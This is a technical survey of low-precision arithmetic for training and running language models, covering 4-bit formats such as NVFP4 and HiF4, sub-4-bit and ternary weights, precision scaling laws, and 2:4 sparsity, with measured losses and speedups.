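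Information theory limits how much any new format could improve on NVFP4. At NVFP4's 4.5 bits per number, no format can reduce the mean squared error of independent, normally distributed numbers below 4^(−4.5), or 0.2% of their variance. By a rough calculation, NVFP4's error is a little under 1%. A perfect format could match that error with around 3.4 bits per number, which would cut memory traffic by about a quarter. Approaching the limit would require encoding many numbers together, and decoding them would take more computation. However, the limit applies only to numbers that are already fixed, and a model trained in a short format can adapt its weights to that format.

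## Experiments in training models with 4-bit numbers

Training a model in a 4-bit format means rounding its gradients, which a finished model doesn't need, as well as its weights and activations. A gradient measures how much the model's error would change if one number in the calculation changed slightly.

Researchers measure the effect of 4-bit arithmetic by training the same model twice on the same data, usually once in BF16 and once mostly in 4 bits, and comparing the losses. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In the runs below, it typically ends between 2.2 and 2.5. At that level, a 1% higher loss means the model gives the correct token about 2% lower probability on average.

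### The three multiplications in a training step

A linear layer multiplies its inputs X by a matrix of weights W to get its outputs Y. Let dX, dW and dY be the gradients of each. One training step performs three multiplications per layer:

$$Y=XW^{\mathsf T},\qquad dX=dY\,W,\qquad dW=dY^{\mathsf T}X$$

Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications. The first computes the layer's output in the forward pass, the second passes the gradient back to the previous layer, and the third computes how to change the weights. All three take the same number of operations, so a chip that used 4-bit numbers only in the forward pass would speed up a third of this work.

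Each of X, W and dY appears in two of the multiplications, once summed along its rows and once along its columns. The blocks of a 4-bit format have to run in the direction of the sum, so software must convert each matrix twice. A weight can therefore have two different rounded values, in which case the backward pass computes gradients for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. Square blocks of 16 × 16 weights avoid the mismatch because the same numbers share a scale factor in both directions. They are less accurate because each scale factor covers 256 numbers instead of 16.

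"4-bit training" refers only to the inputs of these multiplications. Software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and adds the small updates to that copy.

### Why gradients need unbiased rounding

Suppose a gradient, after scaling, is 0.1. The nearest FP4 values are 0 and 0.5, so ordinary rounding always gives 0. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbors at random. If z lies between q⁻ and q⁺, the chance of rounding up is

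$$\Pr[\text{up}]=\frac{z-q^-}{q^+-q^-}$$

Stochastic rounding has a 20% chance of rounding a gradient of 0.1 up to 0.5 and otherwise rounds it down to 0, so the average result is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the correct value. A thousand such gradients should add up to 100. Ordinary rounding gives a total of 0, while stochastic rounding typically gives a total within about 6 of 100. Training adds up gradients over many tokens and steps, so random errors largely cancel, but errors that always point the same way accumulate.

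Stochastic rounding makes each number noisier. In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) found that its squared error was 2.6 times that of ordinary rounding for normally distributed numbers in NVFP4. Most recipes therefore use it only for gradients and round weights and activations to the nearest value.

### Nvidia's recipe and its 10-trillion-token run

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, the longest publicly documented 4-bit run at the time. The recipe combines stochastic rounding of gradients, square blocks for weights, and a Hadamard rotation of the inputs to the weight-gradient multiplication. It also keeps some linear layers in BF16. In this run, these were 16% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network. When Nvidia's engineers quantized every linear layer,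 training diverged: the loss shot up and did not recover. They also resumed the run from the 3.43-trillion-token point several times, removing or reducing one part of the recipe each time, and the loss got worse in every case.

The comparison model used FP8, not BF16. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate (the size of each update) fell. Benchmark scores were close. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for FP8. It did slightly better in mathematics and about three points worse in coding, which the engineers suspect is noise.

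### Quartet II: unbiased rounding with less noise

The first Quartet, from 2025, used MXFP4 in all three multiplications, with stochastic rounding in the backward pass. Quartet II uses NVFP4 and applies the randomness to the scale factors instead of the individual numbers. It rotates the numbers in groups of 128 with random signs and rounds them to the nearest value. For each block of 16 it then computes a correction factor,

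$$S=\frac{\langle x,x\rangle}{\langle x,\hat{x}\rangle}$$

where x is the rotated block and x̂ its rounded version, and multiplies the block's scale factor by S. The correction is usually between 0.94 and 1.06, too fine for an 8-bit scale factor to express, so the software rounds the corrected scale factor stochastically. A scale factor of 1.03, for example, becomes 1.125 with a probability of 24% and 1 otherwise. The result is unbiased, and its squared error is only 4% higher than that of ordinary rounding.

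Quartet II uses an existing method called Four Over Six for the forward pass. The widest gap between neighboring FP4 values is from 4 to 6, so the software tries scaling each block twice, once with its largest number set to 6 and once with it set to 4, and keeps the version with the smaller error. This cuts the squared error by about 16%.

Panferov and colleagues trained models with up to 1.9 billion weights on up to 38 billion tokens, using 4-bit numbers in all linear layers. At the larger sizes, the gap to BF16 was 15 to 25% smaller than with earlier NVFP4 recipes.

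### HiFloat4 and other formats

Taghian and colleagues tested Huawei's HiF4 format on Ascend chips with three models, each trained on 50 billion tokens. They emulated the format by rounding numbers to HiF4 and multiplying them in BF16, so the tests measured its accuracy but not its speed.

HiF4's final gap was 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points smaller than NVFP4's, too small a difference to rank the two formats. They differed much more in how much they relied on stabilizing methods. On the smallest model, HiF4 had a gap of 1.55% with none of these methods, while NVFP4 diverged in every test that omitted its per-tensor scale factor. Stochastic rounding, used alone, widened HiF4's gap by 4.56 points. HiF4's values are more closely spaced, so ordinary rounding introduces little bias, and the noise from stochastic rounding outweighs the bias it removes. Gradients therefore need stochastic rounding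 only when the format is coarse enough.

Several of the same researchers worked on *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues, 2026), which uses square blocks of 32 × 32 for both weights and gradients. These runs also emulated 4-bit arithmetic. The gap grew by 0.3 to 0.5 points when part of the attention calculation used 8 bits instead of 4. More precision shouldn't make a model worse, so differences of a few tenths of a point in these runs may be noise.

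Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model with 4-bit numbers in all 112 eligible linear layers, using UE5M3 scale factors. Its loss on held-out text was 1.9% higher than with BF16, compared with 2.1% higher for Nvidia's recipe. They measured a 21% speedup on Nvidia's hardware from dropping the Hadamard rotation and the BF16 layers, but a full training run with those changes in ordinary NVFP4 had repeated loss spikes and finished with a loss 7.7% higher than with BF16.

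The table lists the main runs. "B" means billion weights, and "MoE" means mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the model.

| Source | Model | Tokens | Linear layers in 4 bits | Final loss gap to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12B | 10 trillion | 84% | 1.5% (to FP8) |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8B | 1 trillion | 85% | 1.5% (MXFP4: 2.5%) |
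| Agrusa and colleagues | 8B | 1 trillion | 85% | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30B MoE | 1 trillion | 85% | under 0.81% |
| Hu and colleagues, UE5M3 | 8B | 189 billion | 100% | 1.9% |
| Rahimifar and colleagues | 1B, 7B, 30B MoE | up to 100 billion | 100% | 1.1%, 0.9%, 0.8% |
| Taghian and colleagues, HiF4 | 1B, 8B, 30B MoE | 50 billion | 100% | 1.25%, 0.85%, 0.88% |

(The percentages leave out the embedding and output layers. In the HiF4 runs, 4-bit multiplications made up 80%, 77% and 96% of all computation.)

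### The trillion-token comparison

Agrusa and colleagues, a group that includes Nvidia engineers and members of the Quartet II team, compared recipes under the same conditions on much longer runs. One of their models was an 8B dense model, in which every weight works on every token. The other was a 30B mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3.2 billion weights per token. They started from Nvidia's 2025 recipe and changed it in four steps:

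1. They replaced the square weight blocks with ordinary blocks of 16.
2. They applied the Hadamard rotation to both backward multiplications.
3. They used Quartet II's unbiased rounding for gradients and Four Over Six for the other inputs to the backward pass.
4. They used Four Over Six in the forward pass as well.

Each step lowered the loss, and the third helped most. After a trillion tokens, the full recipe had reduced the gap to BF16 by 0.24 points on the dense model and 0.36 on the mixture of experts. Three repeated runs of Nvidia's recipe differed by less than 0.07%, so the improvement is real. But only two of the twelve benchmark scores differed from those of Nvidia's recipe by more than the noise, both in favor of the new recipe.

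These results depend on leaving the last 15% of layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues quantized every layer of the 8B model, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, despite the improved rounding. They suspect that 4-bit numbers can't represent what the last layers need, a problem that better rounding would not fix.

This makes the shorter runs in the table less reassuring. The three studies that used 4 bits in every layer stopped at 50, 100 and 189 billion tokens, and the UE5M3 study used the same 8B design that later diverged. A wider scale factor or a finer format may prevent the problem, but these runs were too short to show it.

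Short tests were also a poor guide to which recipe was best. The ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Early in training, the random signs used in the rotation can affect results more than a small difference in recipe quality, and a slight bias in the gradients takes time to accumulate. The gap between recipes also widens when the learning rate falls at the end of training, and short tests stop before then.

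Results from small models can be misleading in the same way. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which tested models of up to 7B, removing stochastic rounding raised the gap only from 0.59% to 0.66%, but Nvidia's engineers found stochastic rounding essential in their 12B run. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) used up to 212 billion tokens, enough to get past the early reshuffling, but its largest model had only 370 million weights.

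### Measured speed

Blackwell's advertised peak throughput with 4-bit numbers is four times its BF16 peak. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) measured how much of that speedup is achieved in real training, using an 8B model on GB200 GPUs. Hu also trained a model on 160 billion tokens with each recipe.

| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | Speedup | Gap in training loss | Gap on held-out text |
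|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia's NVFP4 software, last 4 of 32 blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44× | 0.87% | 0.30% |
| Nvidia's NVFP4 software, all blocks | 27,600 | 1.47× | 1.34% | 0.42% |
| Hu's MXFP4 software, with Hadamard rotation | 37,200 | 1.98× | 2.11% | −0.31% |
| Hu's MXFP4 software, without rotation | 37,900 | 2.01× | 6.53% | 6.7% |

Even the fastest version did only 88% as much work per second as the GPU's BF16 peak. The BF16 run itself reached 44% of that peak. Some of the work, such as attention, stays in 16 bits, and the 4-bit multiplications need preparation. Software has to find scale factors, convert the numbers and store each matrix in two layouts. NVFP4 takes longer to prepare than MXFP4 because of its per-tensor scale factor. Hu's own NVFP4 software reached 32,500 tokens per second, so the more accurate format was also the slower one. (Hu's versions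 ran with a larger batch on each GPU than Nvidia's, which may account for part of their advantage.)

Panferov and colleagues found a similar loss when they timed linear layers alone. On a B200, conversion overhead cancelled the gain for small layers. Layers ran faster only once they were as large as those in a 3B model, and the speedup reached 2.5 times at the layer sizes of a 22B model.

### Does the speedup pay for the loss gap?

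A faster run that ends with a higher loss could catch up by training longer. Nvidia's 8B experiment offers a way to estimate how much longer. After a trillion tokens, MXFP4's gap to BF16 was about 2.5% and NVFP4's about 1.5%. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, so one percentage point cost 36% more training. If every point costs the same factor, closing a gap of g points multiplies the training by

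$$1.36^{\,g}$$

This rule is rough because it rests on one pair of formats at one model size. It implies that Agrusa and colleagues' 8B model, with its 1.2% gap in loss, would need 1.45 times as much training to match BF16. Hu measured a speedup of 1.44 times for a similar split between 4-bit and BF16 layers. By this estimate, 4-bit training would take about as long as BF16 training to reach the same loss.

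The held-out results in Hu's table are more favorable. A gap of 0.30% would require only 10% more training, leaving a net gain of about 1.3 times. Hu's MXFP4 model with rotation even did slightly better than BF16 on held-out text, although its training loss was 2.11% worse. With only one run per recipe, it is hard to know whether to trust the training figure or the held-out one. The net gain from Nvidia's software is therefore probably between nothing and 30%. Software as fast as Hu's could bring it closer to twofold if the held-out result is reliable.

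Training can also finish in higher precision. Nvidia's engineers found that switching to BF16 while the learning rate falls narrows the gap. If the last 20% of training runs in BF16 and the rest runs 1.44 times as fast, the whole run is still 1.32 times as fast as one entirely in BF16.

All of these speedups are relative to BF16. FP8 already has twice the BF16 peak, so moving from 8 bits to 4 is likely to give a smaller speedup. Dally counts the 4-bit peak in full, which is too generous for training with current software.

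### Adoption, and what these runs leave open

New formats take several years to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that the standard 16-bit format and BF16 were each used in half of newly trained models after about three years and became the default within five. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard by around 2028 and thought 4-bit training might follow later. It could identify the training format of only 272 of 837 notable models, and many recent high-profile models were among those it could not identify.

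DeepSeek trained its V3 model in FP8 in 2024, and Nvidia did the same with Nemotron Nano 2. Nvidia has said that it trained Super and Ultra, the larger models of its open Nemotron 3 family, in NVFP4. A released model is evidence that 4-bit training can produce something useful, but measuring how much quality was lost requires training the same model in BF16 for comparison.

The controlled runs are also far smaller than frontier training. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, training a frontier model in 2025 took tens to hundreds of yottaflops, where one yottaflop is 10²⁴ operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the 12B run took about 0.7 yottaflops. The evidence on how the gap changes with scale is mixed. In the Huawei experiments, the gap was generally smaller for larger models. But it tends to widen over long runs, and Nvidia's engineers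 believe that larger models have more outliers. Agrusa and colleagues do not claim that their conclusions extend to larger production runs or to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A divergence that appears only after 300 billion tokens is also a reason to doubt that a one-trillion-token run can rule out problems at 20 or 30 trillion.

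## Whether numbers can shrink below four bits

One model can use numbers of several lengths. A developer might train it in 16 bits, store the finished weights in 2 bits to reduce memory traffic, and convert them back to 16 bits before each multiplication. Going below four bits therefore raises three questions. The easiest is whether a model still works well when its stored weights are that short. The second is whether its activations can be that short too, which faster arithmetic requires. The third is whether its gradients can also be that short, which cheaper training requires.

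### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Most theory on this subject starts from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, who trained 465 language models with up to 1.7 billion weights, most of them much smaller. They found that shortening the numbers raised the loss about as much as removing some of the weights would have:

$$L=\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=N\left(1-e^{-P/\gamma}\right)$$

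N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, P the bits per weight, and the rest are fitted constants. For weights, γ is 2.67. The formula in the main text leaves out an offset, given in an appendix, that changes the exponent to −P/γ + 0.30. The offset matters little at 8 bits but a lot at 2.

The activations and the KV cache (the stored data about the text so far) have their own factors, which multiply together. The table shows the effective share of a model's parameters, calculated from the fitted constants. The last column comes from QuEST, a later training method.

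| Bits | Weights only, main formula | Weights only, with offset | Weights, activations and KV cache, with offsets | QuEST, weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | – | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | – | 0.16 |

With the offset, a model with 10 billion 2-bit weights performs like one with 3.6 billion full-precision weights. It takes half as much memory as the same model at 4 bits. For a fixed amount of memory, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit weights gives 1.5 times as many effective parameters, but switching from 4 to 2 bits adds only 3%. The number of effective parameters is highest at about 2.7 bits per weight.

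Using fewer bits for activations does more damage. With all three parts at 4 bits, a model would need about five times as many weights to compensate. Below 3.1 bits the activation factor becomes negative, so the formula is meaningless, and many experimental runs with 3-bit activations diverged. When training compute is proportional to the number of bits, Kumar and colleagues estimate that 7 to 8 bits is best.

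These constants depend on the training method. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied a Hadamard rotation before rounding, chose the scale that minimizes the error for numbers that follow a bell curve, and ignored the gradients of numbers with large rounding errors. At 4 bits, its models kept 70% of their effective parameters, compared with 23% under the earlier formula for weights and activations, and the best number length fell to 4 bits.

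Dividing each QuEST value by the number of bits gives 0.175 at 4 bits, 0.14 at 3 and 0.08 at 2. Four bits was therefore the most efficient of the three, and 2-bit arithmetic gave less than half as much effective model size per bit. When only the weights were stored at low precision, 2 bits was best. The largest QuEST model had 800 million weights, so these rankings may change at larger sizes.

### Models with 1- to 3-bit weights

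The best-known models below 4 bits are ternary, with weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1. A weight with three possible values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, which gives Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 its name. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026), a study of errors in exporting ternary models, lists successors to BitNet b1.58, including BitNet b1.58 2B4T and BitCPM-CANN, which its developers trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

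The first reports suggested that ternary models could match 16-bit ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoQ*, object that those comparisons used 16-bit models weaker than the current standard. They instead took a finished Llama 3 8B and continued training it with low-bit weights for up to 30 billion tokens. The average score on five reasoning tests fell from 74.6 with 16-bit weights to 71.2 with 2-bit, 69.0 with ternary and 64.1 with 1-bit weights. Using GPTQ, a standard method, to round the weights to 2 bits after training gave 35.9, about what guessing would score.

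The tests also suggest that the effect of further training changes between 3 and 2 bits. At 3 or 4 bits, further training moved the weights by 10 to 20% and restored nearly all of the accuracy. At 2 bits or fewer, it moved them by about 40%, which suggests that training had to find a new solution instead of repairing the old one. Liu and colleagues at Meta got the best results by spending about 90% of the training budget in full precision and the rest with low-bit weights. The low-bit weights save memory when the model runs, but this method does not make training cheaper.

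A larger model with fewer bits per weight can beat a smaller one that takes the same memory. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three models, each with about 7.8 gigabytes of weights. They used k-means, a clustering method, to choose the values that best fit the weights, rather than spacing the values evenly.

| | 4B weights, 16-bit | 12B weights, 4-bit | 31B weights, 1-bit |
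|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval Instruct (coding) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

Reducing numbers from 16 bits to 4 is clearly worthwhile, but going from 4 bits to 1 helps in coding and does little elsewhere. The 1-bit model also needs 2.6 times as much computation per token, in both training and use.

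Maskey and colleagues also fitted a scaling law and concluded from it that the fewest bits are always best for a given amount of memory. That conclusion follows from the formula they chose, a saturating curve without an offset, because (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P falls as P rises for any γ. The trained models are therefore better evidence than the law.

Those models were also trained on little text. If all three used the same 150 billion tokens, the 1-bit model had about 5 training tokens per weight, compared with nearly 2,000 for Llama 3 8B.

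### Heavily trained models lose more

That difference matters because rounding does more harm to a model that has trained for longer. For weights rounded after training, Kumar and colleagues fitted the added loss as

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{0.51}}{N^{0.34}}\,e^{-P/0.59}$$

Training on ten times as many tokens makes the damage from rounding 3.2 times as large, and removing one bit makes it 5.4 times as large. Ten times the data therefore increases the damage about as much as removing 0.7 of a bit. Eventually more training makes the rounded model worse, because the damage grows faster than the original model improves. The damage probably grows with training because a heavily trained model stores more information in each weight. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern and projected that low-bit rounding may be a poor choice for models trained on 100 trillion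 tokens.

The pattern suggests that rounding after training is risky, but it is less clear that short weights are a problem in general. Llama 3 8B, a heavily trained model, lost only 3.4 points after further training at 2 bits. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that models trained with short weights degrade less when they are rounded later. But a few reasoning tests may not reveal everything a model has lost.

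### How much one weight can hold

A weight with b bits can't hold more than b bits of information. Measurements of how much information models store could therefore show the point at which shortening the weights must make models perform worse.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge a model can store by using made-up biographies. Every birthday and employer was random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), they found that a well-trained model stores about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter. Rounding the finished model to 8 bits barely reduced this capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it by more than half.

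Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used to store data.

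A model that holds 3.6 bits per weight can't fit into the same number of 3-bit weights, which suggests a floor at about four bits. This is inconclusive for two reasons. First, the measured capacity depends heavily on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. A model trained on ordinary text may not reach the limit measured with random strings. Second, the argument assumes a fixed number of weights. Two 2-bit weights can hold as much as one 4-bit weight, so a low-bit model can compensate by having more weights, as the 1-bit model did.

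The more useful measurement is how much knowledge a model stores after training with low-bit weights. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) repeated the biography test on models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters. The table shows the share of a 16-bit model's knowledge that each model kept.

| Weights | 2.5M parameters | 10M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
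| 4-bit | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3-bit | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

The loss showed little of this. At 25 million parameters, the ternary model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 1.6 times that of the 16-bit model, but it held only one-eleventh as much knowledge. The short weights could also have held more. The larger ternary models learned the facts and then lost most of them late in training, when the learning rate passed through a particular range. Keeping the learning rate high until the last tenth of training raised the share retained to about 25% at both larger sizes.

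Kumar and colleagues' formula, with the offset included, gives the same share for 1.58 bits. The agreement may be a coincidence, since they trained no models below 3 bits. Still, storing a quarter of the knowledge in a tenth of the bits is reasonable for a phone with little memory, although a ternary model needs about four times as many weights to store as much knowledge. All of these models are tiny, and one of the three 16-bit runs at the largest size collapsed in a similar way, so the numbers are less reliable than the warning against judging low-bit weights by loss alone.

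### Training below four bits

The evidence suggests that training needs more bits. QuEST and the 1-bit models keep the backward pass in 16 bits, so their training is only partly low-bit. Agrusa and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight training run diverged when every layer used a 4-bit format.

Scaling laws disagree about what happens to the penalty as training grows. Under Kumar and colleagues' law it shrinks, because a larger model can spare some of its effective parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that this law fits short floating-point formats badly. After 366 runs they proposed an extra term,

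$$\frac{D^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{\log_2 B}{\gamma\,(E+0.5)^{\delta}(M+0.5)^{\nu}}$$

where E and M are the exponent and mantissa bits and B is the number of values that share a scale factor. (The Greek letters are again fitted constants.) This penalty grows with the amount of data. Beyond some critical amount, more text makes the model worse, and a larger model, a longer format or smaller blocks push that point further away. Sun and colleagues put the best length between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of budgets. In the runs behind the law they shortened only three of the six matrix inputs in a training step, the ones that did the least harm. Shortening one of the more sensitive inputs to 3 bits raised the loss by up to 2%.

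In the first Quartet paper's scaling law, rounding in the forward pass acts like having fewer weights, and rounding in the backward pass acts like having less data. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for each pass that neither more weights nor more data can remove.

A small example shows how such an error can persist. Suppose a model has one weight with an ideal value of 0.25, but only whole numbers are allowed. The best choice is 0. But at 0 the gradient pushes the underlying high-precision weight up until it rounds to 1, then pushes it back down. In Kim and colleagues' version, the rounded weight cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, and the average loss never reaches its minimum.

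The new terms cut the law's mean squared error in predicting the loss of larger models by a factor of 1.6 to 11. Removing the forward term tripled the error, while removing the backward term raised it by only 9%.

The law implies that the best precision rises with training compute. If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit is 1.8 times as fast, the forward pass should switch from 4 to 8 bits at about 10²⁰ operations and the backward pass at about 5 × 10²². Frontier runs use more than 10²⁵ operations, so by this law they should not use 4 bits, let alone 2. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest run behind the law took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

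However, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyzes a simplified theoretical model of training and finds that low precision need not create a permanent floor if the model's width and training time both keep growing, although progress per unit of computation can be slower. It assumes stochastic rounding, whereas Kim and colleagues assume ordinary rounding in the forward pass, so both results can be right.

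### What a chip would gain from two bits

With NVFP4's scale factors, going from 4 to 2 bits would reduce storage from 4.5 to 2.5 bits per number, a factor of 1.8. With blocks of 32 numbers, the factor would be 1.9. Ternary weights could in principle take less space, but software has to pack them awkwardly to get below 2 bits each.

The arithmetic gains less. The table extends the earlier estimates for integer units, which are based on Dally's energy values, to cases where the activations have more bits than the weights.

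| Change | Energy gain, accumulator 8 bits wider than a product | Energy gain, 32-bit accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations both from 4 to 2 bits | 1.6× | 1.1× |
| Weights from 4 to 2 bits, activations stay at 4 | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Weights from 4 to 2 bits, activations stay at 8 | 1.3× | 1.2× |

If the wires that feed the multipliers limit peak speed, shrinking both weights and activations from 4 bits to 2 could still double it. If activations stay at 4 bits, each pair of inputs shrinks only from 8 bits to 6, so peak speed could increase by a factor of 1.33.

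In the earlier example, a B200 runs a model with 100 billion weights for 32 users. If everything is now stored at 4.5 bits, each step of text generation reads 74 gigabytes. Reducing the weights to 2.5 bits and leaving the conversation data alone cuts this to 49 gigabytes, which makes generation 1.5 times as fast and reduces its energy use by a factor of about 1.4. With one user, generation becomes nearly 1.8 times as fast, because almost all of the data is weights.

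Software on existing chips gets part of this gain. Maskey and colleagues ran a 12-billion-weight model on an Nvidia L40S and got 79 tokens per second with 4-bit weights and 120 with 1-bit weights. That is 1.5 times as many, though the weights took up 3.4 times less space, because unpacking the short weights offset much of the advantage. At a batch size of 256, there was no speedup over 16-bit weights, because arithmetic had become the limit and the chip converts the short weights to 16 bits before multiplying.

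Hardware support is the other obstacle. Nvidia's Rubin has no format shorter than 4 bits, and the ParetoQ team has called for Nvidia's tensor cores to support 2-bit integers. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes software that uses 8 bits for each ternary weight because the processor's instructions take 8-bit inputs. A hardwired chip can avoid this problem, and the company Taalas has built one with 3-bit weights.

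All of these gains compare models with the same number of weights, but a 2-bit model needs more weights to match a 4-bit model's loss. By Kumar and colleagues' formula with the offset, it needs 1.9 times as many, which cancels the saving in memory. Maskey and colleagues' constants for k-means weights imply 1.5 times as many weights and 22% less memory. The trade is much worse for arithmetic. By QuEST's figures, a model with 2-bit weights and activations needs 4.4 times as many weights as a 4-bit one, so even a chip with twice the peak speed at 2 bits would take 2.2 times as long to do the same job.

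## How much skipping zeros saves

Shorter formats reduce the resources each multiplication needs, while sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications entirely. If a weight is zero, its product with any activation is zero and adds nothing to the running sum, so computing it wastes time and energy. Trained networks contain few exact zeros, but developers can create them by pruning, which means setting the least important weights to zero.

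### Why scattered zeros are hard to skip

In an ordinary matrix, a weight's place in memory determines which activation it multiplies. A chip that stores only the nonzero weights must also store their positions. A common format records each one's column number, which takes about 16 bits in a large matrix. With 8-bit weights, that format saves space only if more than two-thirds of the weights are zero. A bitmap, which uses one bit per weight to mark the zeros, is much more compact. But with 4-bit weights, it saves space only if more than 25% of them are zero, and halving the storage takes 75%.

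Scattered zeros also make the work uneven. If one row has 10 nonzero weights and the next has 40, units working in lockstep have to wait for the longer row. Chips read memory in blocks, so fetching the few activations that match scattered weights also brings in a lot of unneeded data. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues report in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that the speed gain from scattered zeros is negligible and sometimes negative, even when 95% of the weights are zero.

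### Two out of every four

Mishra and colleagues at Nvidia describe a fixed pattern, called 2:4 sparsity, that avoids these problems. In every group of four consecutive weights, at least two must be zero. The simplest way to prune to this pattern is to keep the two weights with the largest absolute values in each group. The table shows a row of eight weights.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
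| Original weights | 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.1, −0.05, 0.02, 0.3 |
| Kept | 0.9, −0.8 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Positions, counting from 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 3 |
| Stored indices | 00, 01 | 00, 11 |

For the second group, the chip reads 0.1 and 0.3, uses the indices to pick the first and fourth of the four matching activations, and performs two multiplications. The whole row takes four multiplications instead of eight. Every group takes exactly two, so no unit has to wait for another. The maximum gain is therefore a factor of 2, even for a group with three zeros, because it still takes up two places.

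The four indices take up 8 bits. With 16-bit weights, the row shrinks by 44%, from 128 bits to 72. With 4-bit weights, it shrinks by only 25%, from 32 bits to 24.

The pattern also removes some larger weights while keeping smaller ones. In the example, it drops 0.7 and 0.6 but keeps 0.1. The row loses 35% of its sum of squared weights, whereas dropping its four smallest weights would have lost 4%. For normally distributed weights, the losses are about 13% and 7%.

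### From image networks to language models

Nvidia introduced 2:4 sparsity with the A100, raising the chip's peak 8-bit rate from 624 to 1,248 trillion operations per second. Large matrix multiplications ran nearly twice as fast. To preserve accuracy, Mishra and colleagues trained a network, pruned it once and then repeated the full training with the zeros fixed. They report that this worked on a wide range of networks of the time, though each network had to be trained twice.

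Language models have proved harder to prune. In *SlideSparse*, Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that the 2:4 pattern reduced the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on reasoning tasks from 54.0% to 15.3%. Larger models lose less accuracy. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) pruned only the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, without retraining, and its average score on four tests fell from 71.7 to 60.3.

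Retraining can recover much of the loss. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) tested Sparse-Llama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers pruned to 2:4 and retrained on 13 billion tokens. The speeds below are for one H100 running vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. None of the differences on GSM8K, a mathematics test, is statistically significant.

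| | Weights, GiB | Reading prompts, thousand tokens/s | Generating, one user, tokens/s | Generating, 64 users, tokens/s | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 15.0 | 41.4 | 136 | 6,424 | 59.6% |
| BF16, 2:4 | 9.3 | 40.7 | 115 | 6,477 | 62.4% |
| FP8 | 8.5 | 58.9 | 198 | 8,556 | 56.8% |
| FP8, 2:4 | 6.1 | 74.6 | 234 | 9,914 | 61.2% |

In FP8, sparsity makes the model 27% faster at reading prompts and 16 to 18% faster at generating text. In BF16, sparsity doesn't make the model any faster. Qin measured a 1.4-fold speedup for the BF16 matrix multiplications alone, so the problem was apparently vLLM's poor software for that case.

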